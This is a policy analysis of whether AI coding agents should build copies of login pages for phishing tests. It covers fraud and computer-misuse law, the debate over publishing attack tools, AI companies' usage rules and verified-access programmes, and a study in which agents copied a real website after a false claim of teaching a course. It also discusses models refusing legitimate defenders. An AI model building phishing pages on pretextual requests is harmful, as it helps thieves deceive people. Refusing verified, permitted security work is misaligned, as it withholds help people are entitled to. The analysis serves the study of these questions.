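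Prosecutors may prefer to use fraud law against phishing. Section 7 of the *Fraud Act 2006* covers anyone who makes or supplies an article knowing that it is designed for fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years, compared with two under section 3A, and articles again include programs and data. The Crown Prosecution Service lists cloned websites among the things that prosecutors could charge under this Act. The Act's official notes illustrate section 7 with devices that make electricity meters under-record. Those devices have no obvious honest use, but a phishing page can be made for a genuine staff exercise. Such a page isn't an article for fraud, however exact the copy, because fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or expose someone to loss.

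Section 7 requires knowledge or intention, so it poses less risk to a maker who only suspects fraud than section 3A does to one who believes misuse is likely. But section 7 applies as soon as someone makes the page, whereas the belief offence in section 3A applies only to supplying or offering it.

Germany's version alarmed the professionals the Convention was supposed to spare. Section 202c of the criminal code, in force since August 2007, prohibits preparing certain computer crimes by making or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. The government had written in its explanation of the bill that the law could cover a program even if crime was only one of its purposes. The head of a penetration-testing firm and a computer science professor in Berlin were among those who challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. The professor gave security tools to his students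 and posted the tools on a website where anyone could download them. He assumed that a few students misused them, and people had told him of cases.

In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), decided on 18 May, the court declined to take up the complaints, but its reasons gave the complainants most of what they wanted. It read the offence as covering only programs that someone developed or modified with the intention of using them for the crimes in question, and that intention must show itself objectively. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, doesn't bring a program within the offence, so dual-use tools fall outside it. Slides on the ruling from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, quote the court's conclusion that most of the complainants' programs weren't covered. Where a program was covered, the complainants lacked the necessary intent.

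That second point protects testers who handle real malware. According to the editor's summary of the Bundesverfassungsgericht decision, a tester may obtain or pass on even a program made for crime to check a system with the consent of whoever controls it. This holds even if the program comes from a dubious forum whose other users probably have criminal aims. But conditional intent is enough for guilt, according to the same summary. In German law this means roughly that a person recognises that a crime may follow and accepts it. Someone who passes on a program built for crime without a test in mind can't escape liability merely by saying they hoped the recipient wouldn't misuse it.

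### From published tools to pages built on request

The case for building phishing pages on request has an advantage that the older dispute lacked, because most of a phishing page is ordinary web code. Coding agents routinely make login forms, match a company's colours and logo, and write the code that receives what a visitor types. An agent that refuses to do this whenever the result might deceive someone will sometimes refuse the insurer's own web developer. scriptjunkie's outline includes a similar objection to bans on "evasive" or "concealing" code, namely that antivirus and other defensive products depend on the same functions.

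Supporters can also appeal to consistency. Gophish, a phishing simulator, is free to anyone, and few security professionals consider its publication scandalous. It would be odd to let a skilled programmer have it but deny an equivalent to a charity's only IT worker because that person needs help with the code. If a page built by the agent were later used in a theft, the agent's operator might be able to help identify the thief, which the publisher of a free download normally can't.

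These are real strengths, but the analogy treats the agent as a publisher. Someone who publishes a phishing framework releases the same tool to everyone and knows nothing about a particular user, whereas an agent builds a page for one person who has named the company to imitate. *Misconceptions* itself distinguishes an attacker's capability (knowledge and tools) from opportunity (a vulnerable target), and argues that a published tool supplies only capability. A working copy of the insurer's login page is already tailored to a target, so the attacker has less left to do, though they still have to get people to visit it.

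Much of the public benefit disappears as well. Security companies can study a published tool and write software to detect it, and students can read its code, but only the requester sees a page that an agent builds in a private session. The requester may learn something or run a useful exercise, but no defender elsewhere gets advance warning. Serper's reason for preferring a known tool to an unknown one could even count against the agent, if its pages are new and varied enough that detection software doesn't recognise them.

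The legal protections for publishers are also a poor fit for a custom page. British prosecutors are supposed to ask whether an article is sold through legitimate channels, is widely used for legitimate purposes and has a substantial number of installations. An established phishing simulator might meet these criteria, but a new page has no sales or installations, so a prosecutor would have to consider the purpose of that one page. The German court's test depends on the intention behind a program's development. For a general tool, that is usually the developer's intention, which the documentation and design may reveal. When a page is made to order, the requester's intention seems at least as important, and the requester may be lying about it.

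An AI company doesn't automatically commit a crime under these rules when its agent helps a thief. Section 3A requires someone to believe that a particular page will probably assist a crime, and if no employee read the request, it is unclear who that would be. The Budapest Convention's rules on corporate liability depend on what a natural person, such as a director, did or failed to supervise. They don't settle whether a company believes what its model could have inferred from a conversation. If nearly everyone who asked for a copy of a bank's login page were a thief, and the company knew it, a court might easily infer a belief about each page, despite the notes' warning that a belief about proportions isn't enough. If thieves were rare, the company could honestly believe that any given page was probably harmless, and the law would permit it to build the page but not require it to.

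Gretzky refuses to supply Evilginx's site-specific configuration files, which suggests that an author can support open tools without accepting every request to tailor them. He may just want to avoid the work. Still, a coding agent that built a working copy of a named company's login page would be supplying the part he withholds.

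## The case for refusing

The best-known opponents of publishing attack tools were Andrew Thompson, who worked at FireEye/Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, and Richard Bejtlich, Mandiant's former chief security officer. They objected that published tools save intruders money, which is also a reason not to build phishing pages on request. Phishing raises further problems that most attack tools don't, because it works by deceiving a person and usually impersonates another company.

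### Sparing intruders the cost of their tools

Thompson agreed that attacking systems with permission improves security and that good tools help. But in a post that Miessler quotes in *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, he objected to releasing those tools on the public internet. According to *Misconceptions*, he saw "no viable justification" for that.

In the blog post *Adding to the Dialogue*, a US Air Force veteran sides with Thompson, arguing that intruders have limited time and money, and whatever they spend on writing tools they can't spend on something else. Critics argued that criminals would write their own tools if nobody published any. The veteran agrees, but thinks this supports Thompson's position because writing the tools would use up their time and money.

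Bejtlich made a similar argument in TechRadar. He wrote that defenders had spent a decade trying to make intrusions more expensive, while testers and researchers were paying the intruders' development costs. He added that the most capable groups are few and don't attack everybody, but any criminal can use a published tool. And when many groups use the same tool, investigators can't use it to identify who was responsible.

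*Misconceptions* answers that intruders who use public tools are easier to catch unless they put work into modifying the tools, and that investigators have other ways to identify a group. The first answer assumes that victims can use what defenders know. *Adding to the Dialogue* doubts this because, in its author's experience, most companies can barely manage basic security. Miessler cites a 2018 Gartner study in which 35% of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer had no security staff. Companies like these don't benefit much from a published tool, but criminals can still use it against them.

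The cost argument also applies to phishing pages, but phishing kits already cover the popular banks, so a coding agent saves an attacker the most work on a target that no kit includes, such as a mid-sized insurer. The attacker would otherwise have to copy that login page by hand, while a coding agent can copy pages for one target after another. De la Hoz (2025), in *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites*, reported that attackers were already using v0, an AI website builder from Vercel, to imitate real sign-in pages.

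But criminals' use of a tool doesn't show that they needed it. Thompson had unusually good data on breaches and could name a hacking group, APT33, that used Empire and Mimikatz, but such data can't show what the group would have done without them. Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, asked whether it is ethical to make attacks easy for people who couldn't otherwise carry them out. The case for refusing to build phishing pages depends a lot on how many of these people there are.

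### Treating some tools differently

According to *Adding to the Dialogue*, Thompson had in mind a spectrum of tool classes, only some of which might need restricting. The post compares this to medicine, where pharmacies sell some drugs over the counter and others only on prescription. Thompson's critics often responded to a proposal he hadn't made. Some pointed out that attackers use Windows too, as if he wanted to restrict operating systems. The post's author accepts that restrictions would keep some people out, and thinks that is reasonable in a field where mistakes can be disastrous.

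The best reply to calls for restrictions is that nobody can draw the line between offensive and defensive tools. Scriptjunkie's outline, *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019), includes the point that Metasploit's developers could rename their popular collection of attack code MetaHunt and present it as a defensive product. Bejtlich agreed that the two kinds of tool are hard to separate.

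Phishing pages are easier to define than most attack tools. An AI company could define them as pages that imitate a named organisation's login page and collect what visitors type, and describing such a page differently wouldn't exempt it. This definition covers some legitimate work, such as a phishing exercise for staff or the organisation's own developer rebuilding its site, but it excludes nearly everything else people ask coding agents to do.

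Bejtlich saw no point in asking researchers to keep their tools private. One reason, given in scriptjunkie's outline, is that people who publish tools already believe in publishing them, so a voluntary code would change nothing. The outline also compares enforcing a ban to stopping illegal music sharing. These objections are about thousands of independent authors, but an AI company can decide alone what its own agent will build. It still can't stop a thief from trying a competitor's agent.

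### People who have not agreed to take part

A company can authorize an attack on its servers because it owns them. It has much less right to consent on behalf of its employees, whom a phishing test deceives and who may learn of the test only after typing in a password. The person who requests a phishing page has agreed to the plan, and perhaps a client has too, but the people who will see the page have no say in the conversation with the agent.

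This objection doesn't justify refusing every request, because it would also rule out the simulations that phishing platforms run. Employers can deal with much of the problem by telling staff that fake phishing messages will arrive from time to time, without saying when. Attack Simulator's terms already require subscribers to inform employees and get their consent. Employees who consent agree to be deceived within limits, much as volunteers in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo. Even without consent, the harm from a well-run test is usually brief embarrassment and a short lesson.

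The objection is much stronger when no platform controls who sees the page. The insurer's employees may have agreed to tests by their employer, but its customers have not, and a working copy of the login page would fool them just as well.

The company whose page is imitated may not have agreed to the test. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) forbids impersonating organisations "without consent or legal right". An insurer's security manager who copies the insurer's own login page with the directors' approval meets that standard, but one who copies a bank's page probably doesn't. Even if the test is honest, employees may ring the bank's fraud line, and the bank's security staff may spend a morning getting the page taken down. NGP VAN similarly had to respond in 2018 to a test it hadn't agreed to. If the page spreads beyond the test, the bank's customers could lose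 money.

Testers aren't entitled to use a bank's name just because it makes a test more realistic. They do have a good reason to want realism, since criminals imitate banks without asking, and they can argue that an exercise using only the employer's own page is too easy. Platforms don't normally get the bank's permission either, but they keep the link away from the bank's customers, which probably matters more to the bank than being asked.

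### What testers can use instead

An agent that refuses honest testers does little damage if they can easily get what they need elsewhere. Suppose a refusal costs an honest requester $200 in time, and building the page for a thief adds $20,000 to victims' losses. Refusing everyone then does less harm than building for everyone if more than about one requester in 100 is a thief. But if the thief could have found a kit nearly as good, so that the agent's page adds only $400 to those losses, refusing is better only when more than a third of requesters are thieves. These amounts are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the case for refusing depends on testers having good substitutes and thieves having poor ones.

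Testers have alternatives to a coding agent for routine exercises. A company can subscribe to a phishing platform, or run Gophish for free if it has someone who can set it up.

Custom tests are harder to replace. A platform's library probably won't include the insurer's in-house claims system, and a red team may want to reproduce the methods of a particular criminal group. Microsoft and others let customers write their own simulated attacks, which covers some of these cases. For the rest, a red team can write the page itself, as red teams did before coding agents existed. A refusal therefore adds hours of work for a red team, but a charity with one overworked IT employee might give up on the test.

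A blanket refusal also turns away a developer at a phishing simulation company who asks a coding agent for a new login template. Such developers build the platforms that are supposed to make the agent's help unnecessary.

Supporters of refusal can also argue that training doesn't require capturing real passwords. An agent could decline to write the part of a page that stores or sends them, and a trainer could still count how many people entered one. That is enough for most awareness training, but some red teams need the passwords themselves. They may have to log in with one to show the client how far an intruder would get, or to find out whether a second login step would stop the intruder.

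Leaving out the credential capture also wouldn't stop every thief, since those who can program could add it themselves. It would still hinder others, because many of the AI-made pages that Ji and colleagues tested looked right but didn't work.

A coding agent has the strongest case for refusing when a stranger asks for a working copy of another organisation's login page. If the page imitates the requester's own company and stores nothing visitors type, refusal is hardest to defend, although the agent may have only the requester's word that the company is theirs.

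### Anthropic's two sections

AI companies' published rules bind the people who use their agents. A user who breaks them can lose the account even when the model complies, so a careful tester has to know what the rules mean.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who uses the company's Claude models, including through its coding agent, Claude Code. One section bans gaining unauthorised access to computers through technical attacks or social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), but exempts security testing and tool development that the system's owner has authorised. A separate section on fraud bans generating content for phishing, "including websites or domains that mimic legitimate webpages", and has no exemption of its own.

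On a strict reading, Anthropic deliberately left an exemption out of its rules on fraud. The exemption in its section on computer compromise begins "This section", so it doesn't extend to fraud. The section on surveillance has its own exemption for authorised security research, so the drafters evidently add exemptions where they want them. The section on disinformation also bans impersonating real entities to mislead people about where content comes from, and excepts only clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. A phishing test is unlikely to fit that exception, because disclosing the test would defeat most of its purpose.

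A good argument supports a more lenient reading. The fraud section lists social engineering and malware alongside phishing, but the section on computer compromise also covers those two and exempts authorised work. If the fraud section banned them even with the system owner's consent, it would cancel much of that exemption. It makes more sense to read the whole list as being about fraud, which an authorised exercise isn't. The phrase about websites that mimic legitimate ones is harder to read this way, because it describes how a page looks and not what anyone does with it.

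Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* makes the lenient reading harder to defend because it lists creating websites that mimic legitimate webpages as a harmful use of agents, separately from phishing and fraud. Taken literally, that would include a developer's test copy of the insurer's own site. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic said that this guidance doesn't replace or supersede the policy, so the policy's unclear wording still applies. Anthropic also promised to continue supporting work that strengthens cybersecurity, but its example is finding vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent, which doesn't involve testing people.

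A red team with a signed contract to phish the insurer's staff therefore can't be sure whether its phishing page is allowed. The lenient reading looks sound if the page copies the insurer's own login page, because the company being imitated has authorised the test. If the page copies a bank's, the insurer's authorisation arguably doesn't cover the imitation. Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards to users who pass its Cyber Verification Program, but the fraud section doesn't mention the programme, so approval may not settle whether the page is allowed.

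A team also can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether its request complies with the policy. Anthropic says that running into a block doesn't by itself mean a user has violated the policy, and presumably a request that goes through isn't proof of compliance. A team that guesses wrong could have its account suspended or closed, so it is prudent to get an answer from Anthropic before starting.

### OpenAI, Google and Lovable

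Other companies word their bans differently. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026, in force since 20 November), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), and Lovable's *Platform Rules* (2026). Lovable's AI builds websites and apps from a user's description, and the company can host them.

| Company | What it bans | Exceptions that might help a tester |
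|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Content for phishing, including sites that mimic legitimate webpages | Authorised testing, but only in the section on computer compromise |
| OpenAI | "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | Case-by-case approval for specific partners |
| Google | Content that facilitates phishing; frauds, scams and other deceptive actions | Possible exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm |
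| Lovable | Fake login pages that mislead people; one-to-one copies of known sites with real names and logos | Educational and awareness content; clearly labelled fiction |

None of the four explicitly permits an authorised phishing test. OpenAI's usage policies never mention phishing, but a phishing exercise involves deceit and impersonation. Elsewhere OpenAI bans breaching "another's" system and "unsolicited safety testing", which suggests it accepts testing by invitation. Its ban on impersonation has no such qualification, although its 2025 guidance for ChatGPT agent allowed for consent.

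The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more permissive. Under it, a model should refuse a user who indicates an illicit purpose. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should normally assume good intentions and help, and it should never ask about the purpose in order to decide. In one example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, and the model should calculate it unless the user has said they want to build the bomb.

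A model could follow its instructions and build a phishing page that the user had no right to request. OpenAI explains that spam and scams are hard to prevent through a model's behaviour because they depend on what people do with the content afterwards. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. OpenAI therefore handles these violations mainly at the level of the whole system, where it can, for instance, close accounts. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for help with phishing.

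Someone who favours refusal can accept the bomb example and still object to this approach for phishing pages. Calculating the volume of a sphere is schoolwork and brings nobody much closer to a bomb, but a working copy of a bank's login page is a large part of what a phisher needs. The phisher also keeps the page if their account is later closed.

Google's policy is more open to a staff exercise, which is plausibly educational. But it says only that Google "may" make exceptions and gives no procedure for requesting one, so a security manager can't tell in advance whether a test qualifies. Google added the wording on exceptions when it updated the policy, and its *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the update introduced no new policies and didn't change enforcement.

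Lovable's rules are the clearest for a red team that wants an exact copy of a real login page. Lovable treats such copies as malicious and removes them. It would probably accept a lesson about phishing or a labelled imitation.

Lovable has a strong reason to be strict because criminals have used its service heavily. TechRadar's *Top AI website builder Lovable hit in worrying cyberattack* reports that the security firm Proofpoint has seen "tens of thousands" of Lovable web addresses in malicious campaigns since February 2025. Trend Micro counted only 43 abusive sites on Lovable's hosting and 52 on Vercel's, but it counted sites in its own analysis, not addresses in phishing emails.

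A company that finds a copy of its site on Lovable can report it by email. In its *Phishing/Fraud Report*, Lovable asks for the fake page's address, the real site's address and proof of brand ownership, and promises to act on confirmed violations within 24 hours. Lovable thus requires proof from the imitated company, after the page is already online, but not from the person who asked for the copy.

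## The case for verified access

Lovable asks for proof from the imitated company once a fake page is online. An AI company could instead ask the requester for proof before its agent builds the page. The argument for this is that the same page is much riskier in the hands of a thief than a red team, so the company should find out who is asking. OpenAI and Anthropic already check requesters for other security work, through the two largest programmes of this kind. The programmes' terms show what such a check involves, but don't mention phishing pages.

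### Checking the user as well as the request

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The person may want to fix the code or to break into a system that runs it. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to stop attackers have tended to obstruct people trying to fix their code. Two months later, OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user and the evidence that they can be trusted, as well as on the model.

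Anthropic reasoned similarly when it explained the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which are separate AI systems that screen requests for dangerous uses. It classes penetration testing and red teaming as high-risk dual use, and says the difference between legitimate and harmful cases is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The company expected to block this work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to give access only to people it knows are trustworthy.

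The blocks also affected defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

The case for verified access depends on how well the check tells honest requesters from thieves, as some invented figures show. Suppose, as before, that a refusal costs an honest requester $200, that building the page for a thief adds $20,000 to victims' losses, and that one requester in 100 is a thief. Building the page for all 100 costs $20,000, and refusing them all costs $19,800. If a check takes $20 of each honest requester's time, wrongly turns away a tenth of them, and lets through a tenth of the thieves, the expected cost falls to about $6,000. If it instead turns away half of the honest requesters and lets through half of the thieves, the expected cost is about $21,900, which is worse than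 either building the page for everyone or refusing everyone.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic loosens its security-related safeguards for professionals it has approved. It offered one level of access until October 2026, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now describes three. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, red teaming and attack tool development. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Every tier prohibits certain uses, such as extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent.

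Individuals with a paid plan can apply for Defense Access. They need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Only organisations can apply for the other two tiers.

Suppose the insurer has its own red team and wants Red Team Access. It has to prove it has a security programme, for example with a current certificate from a recognised security audit or a paid bug bounty (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. It also has to name the team and its leader and give the team's approximate size. It can show the team's competence with professional certifications, published work or a redacted report of an internal test. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

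The insurer must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This resembles NIST's advice to get management's written approval, but Anthropic's list doesn't include the approvals themselves. The insurer makes a general promise about tests it may not have planned yet.

Established testing firms can qualify with a single credential in the firm's own name. Accreditation under Britain's CHECK scheme is enough, and so is recent credit for finding a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such a credential needs all of the following:

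- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Anthropic's evidence lists for testing firms don't include confirmation that each test is authorised. Finding a serious software flaw shows that a firm is skilled, but it is little evidence that the firm gets permission before sending people fake emails.

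Every Red Team applicant also attests to security controls, including background checks, devices and accounts that the organisation controls, limits on outbound network connections, and phishing-resistant login. Anthropic's software enforces some of these controls. For instance, an organisation using the company's developer console can't activate the access until it has turned off API keys, the codes that let a program log in without a person.

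An organisation can give Red Team Access to at most 75 people and Specialized Access to at most 25, all from the team named in its application. If it exceeds the limit in the developer console, every workspace there loses that access until the organisation is back within the limit. Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for certain models can keep that exemption for internal work.

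Approval covers only work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A testing firm that wants to use Claude for clients has to apply again, usually to run what Anthropic calls a managed service. The firm's staff operate the model and review the finished work before the client gets it.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains part of the thinking behind such limits. The greatest risk comes from letting someone steer a model directly, and the risk is much lower if they can receive only a specific output, such as a software patch. This restriction works for patches because they are hard to misuse, but not for phishing pages, because the finished page is what a thief wants.

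Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team decisions. An approved red team doesn't have to apply again for each test, whereas Trend Micro checks the recipients' domains every time a customer launches a simulation.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. It added identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only route for researchers who needed more permissive models. In April, OpenAI announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less, for customers in the highest tiers. OpenAI was calling the next version Daybreak by late May, when Grainger College of Engineering's *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense*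 (2026) quoted one of the college's professors about it.

In August, OpenAI split access into Daybreak Blue, for general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red, for models trained for security work. It introduced a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

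Individual adults, companies and governments can apply for Blue. Red is now open only to approved businesses. OpenAI offered both tiers to individuals in August, and a few individuals still have Red as an exception. OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Unlike Anthropic, it gives no detailed list of acceptable evidence.

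After an organisation is approved, its owner still has to turn Daybreak on for particular employees or projects. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user then has to turn on a setting that is off by default. A developer at an approved company who asks for an ordinary login form therefore works under the standard safeguards unless somebody has deliberately changed them.

Customers may not resell Daybreak access, build it into a product or let outsiders use it. They may test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, which seems to let a consultancy test a client's network. But OpenAI also says Daybreak is for internal use only, and directs anyone with customer-facing work to a separate partner programme.

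Approved users must agree to a policy against cyber abuse, which OpenAI defines as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The definition includes dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". The last phrase is useful because it covers testers who have a real client but exceed what that client could permit. The contractor in the 2018 NGP VAN case might well have broken such a rule.

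OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on a test the company built from advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests under standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

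Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removes only the screening OpenAI applies outside the model. Sol's own training still leads it to refuse, and only a model trained differently avoids those refusals. The test consists of unusually sensitive requests, so it is a poor guide to how much Blue helps with everyday security work. But it shows that an AI company can verify a customer thoroughly and still give them a model that refuses their requests. Verified access for phishing-page requests would therefore need a model that will build the pages.

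### Where the programmes stand on the ladder of checks

Both programmes vet buyers, like the customer checks for Cobalt Strike. But in each, the company verifies some facts, mostly about the customer, and relies on attestation for others.

| Question | Anthropic, Red Team Access | OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Type of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the applicant? | Identity documents and business registration | Identity and trust verification | Verification |
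| Does it do security work? | Audits, accreditation, certifications or test reports | Information supplied on request | Verification at Anthropic, less clear at OpenAI |
| Are its accounts secure? | A statement about controls, some of which software enforces | A verified security setup, for GPT-6 Cyber | Mixed |
| Is each test authorised? | A general confirmation, from in-house and government teams | Agreement to the cyber abuse policy | Attestation |
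| Has the imitated company agreed? | No check | No check | None |

Unlike the seller of Cobalt Strike, the AI companies run their product themselves, so they can monitor what an approved customer asks for and withdraw access the same day.

Neither company has an equivalent of domain verification, so a phishing platform still has more information about the target. Anthropic does use a similar technique for customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, who must run a command to show that they administer the cloud account. This proves that they control their own account, but it doesn't prove that the owner of another system wants it attacked.

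### Neither programme names phishing pages

Anthropic's description of its programme mentions phishing only in the phrase "phishing-resistant", in reference to logins. OpenAI's description of Daybreak doesn't mention phishing. Whether an approved red team could get a phishing page therefore depends on how each company classifies the request.

Under Anthropic's categories for Fable 5, a copied login page for a staff exercise could plausibly count as security awareness training, credential theft or social engineering. Anthropic classes awareness training as benign, credential theft as high-risk dual use, and phishing that delivers malware as prohibited. Fraud that relies on social engineering, with no malware or other technical attack, is outside the scope of the cybersecurity classifiers, though other classifiers may block it.

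How Anthropic classifies a phishing page matters because the Cyber Verification Program adjusts only the cybersecurity safeguards. Approval might unlock the page if Anthropic treats it as a credential attack, but a verified red team could still be refused if Anthropic treats it as fraud. Anthropic wrote these categories for Fable 5, which the programme doesn't cover, so they are only a guide. The usage policy also applies to members in full, and its ban on phishing content has no exemption of its own.

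OpenAI's position has shifted, at least as the company describes it. In February it said it trained its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* reported that the company continued to block credential theft even for verified defenders. But in one example OpenAI published in August, GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied software that decrypts a browser's stored cookies, which can include the data that keeps people logged in. The other models refused the request.

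That suggests OpenAI is willing to build sensitive tools for Red customers, and an authorised staff exercise doesn't seem to meet its definition of cyber abuse. But OpenAI's general ban on impersonation still applies to those customers, so it's unclear whether a copy of another company's login page would be allowed.

### Individuals and small firms

The people who most need a coding agent's help are often the least able to pass its maker's checks. A charity with one IT worker has no red team to name, and a student team has no annual report or client references. Freelance testers can't apply as individuals for either company's red-team tier, however experienced they are, and a one-person firm can't supply two certified testers.

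An honest team with enough money and skill could still fail verification for reasons unrelated to its conduct. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the company also considers the legal environment where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Outflank's list of excluded countries could also rule out honest, competent teams.

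Verification will also reject some eligible applicants by mistake. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected this and offered a form for appeals. Applicants can now reapply after seven days.

The companies have several replies. Individuals can still apply for the lower tiers, and Anthropic has a route for smaller firms. OpenAI says it wants to reach legitimate defenders "large and small". Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for work on the security of open-source software, which many volunteers maintain. The credits help people who fix software, but not a charity that wants to find out whether its staff would give away a password.

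A better reply for phishing pages is that the charity would be no better off under a blanket refusal. Verification helps the organisations that pass, and the others can still use commercial platforms and free tools such as Gophish. The charity is worse off only compared with having an agent that builds the page for anyone, and how much worse depends on whether someone with little time can manage with those alternatives.

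### Companies as gatekeepers

A check also gives power to whoever runs it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations that had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. An AI company that approves one security company and not its rival can affect which of them succeeds. AI companies also have a commercial interest in selective access. Axios noted that it let Anthropic and OpenAI make money from their most capable models while they were considering going public.

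Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that decisions about releasing such models are the responsibility of more than one company. It predicts eventual regulation and calls for more transparency and information sharing in the meantime.

OpenAI partly agrees. It says it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wants to rely on clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, and to automate them over time. Such criteria work well for identity, since a passport is either genuine or not. But OpenAI also currently considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity generally, which somebody has to judge. Anthropic publishes more specific requirements but says meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

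Governments could decide who gets access instead, and they have already played a part in such decisions. According to The Next Web, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 partners that the government had approved. But the security profession hasn't always welcomed government control. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking it to lift the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter and told Axios that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. Anthropic later made Fable 5 available again worldwide.

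The worry about kingmakers is less serious for phishing pages than for finding software flaws. A company without access to the best model may miss a flaw that its competitor finds, and no free download will replace that access, but a company that can't get a phishing page from Claude can build a comparable one by other means. The more practical complaint is that neither AI company says whether approval would cover phishing pages, so applicants don't know what they are applying for. The companies could fix this by publishing the answer, without settling who should control access.

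### Stolen and misused accounts

An identity check confirms who was given an account, but not who is using it now. If approved accounts can do things that ordinary ones can't, criminals have a reason to steal them, and a program that approves thousands of people creates thousands of targets. Phishing is one of the usual ways to steal an account.

Both companies have responded by making the accounts harder to take over. OpenAI announced that approved users would need phishing-resistant logins from June 2026, and that individuals in Daybreak would need hardware security keys from September. These small devices prove the user's identity cryptographically and won't complete a login for the wrong website, so a fake page captures nothing an attacker can reuse. Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant logins for Red Team Access and will extend the requirement to Defense Access on 15 December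 2026. Anthropic's limits on user numbers also reduce the number of accounts worth stealing, and OpenAI's switch gives fewer employees the extra capability.

Verification doesn't stop an employee of an approved firm from using the access for theft. To prevent that, the companies granting access have to rely on the firm's background checks and their own monitoring. Monitoring may catch someone who asks for ransomware, which an honest tester has little reason to want, but it is much less likely to catch someone who asks for a copy of a bank's login page, which an honest colleague could request for an exercise.

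## Can a coding agent tell an authorised request from an attack?

Even if a company vets its customers carefully, its coding agent still has to respond to each request. The agent can judge a request only from the wording, the files it can open and the user's later requests. In tests, agents have built phishing sites for people who gave a false reason, and AI models have also refused people who gave a true one.

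### Forty agents and an invented instructor

Malloy and Bissyande published the most direct test in February 2026. They asked 40 coding agents, running models from eight companies, to copy a real website, and gave each agent a picture of it. They tried five versions of the request on each agent and collected 200 sets of code. Every version included a false claim that the request came from the instructor of an undergraduate cybersecurity course.

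They counted an attempt as successful if the code ran without errors and displayed a web page. They judged each copy by comparing a screenshot of it with the original pixel by pixel, then rescaled the scores so that the closest copy got 100% and the least similar got 0%. They reported results for 37 of the 40 models, with five attempts each.

| Model family | Models listed | Attempts that displayed a page | Similarity score |
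|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5 | 23 of 25 | 18–25% |
| GPT | 5 | 18 of 25 | 27–100% |
| Grok | 5 | 18 of 25 | 0–25% |
| Claude | 5 | 17 of 25 | 17–23% |
| Qwen | 5 | 5 of 25 | 31% (one model) |
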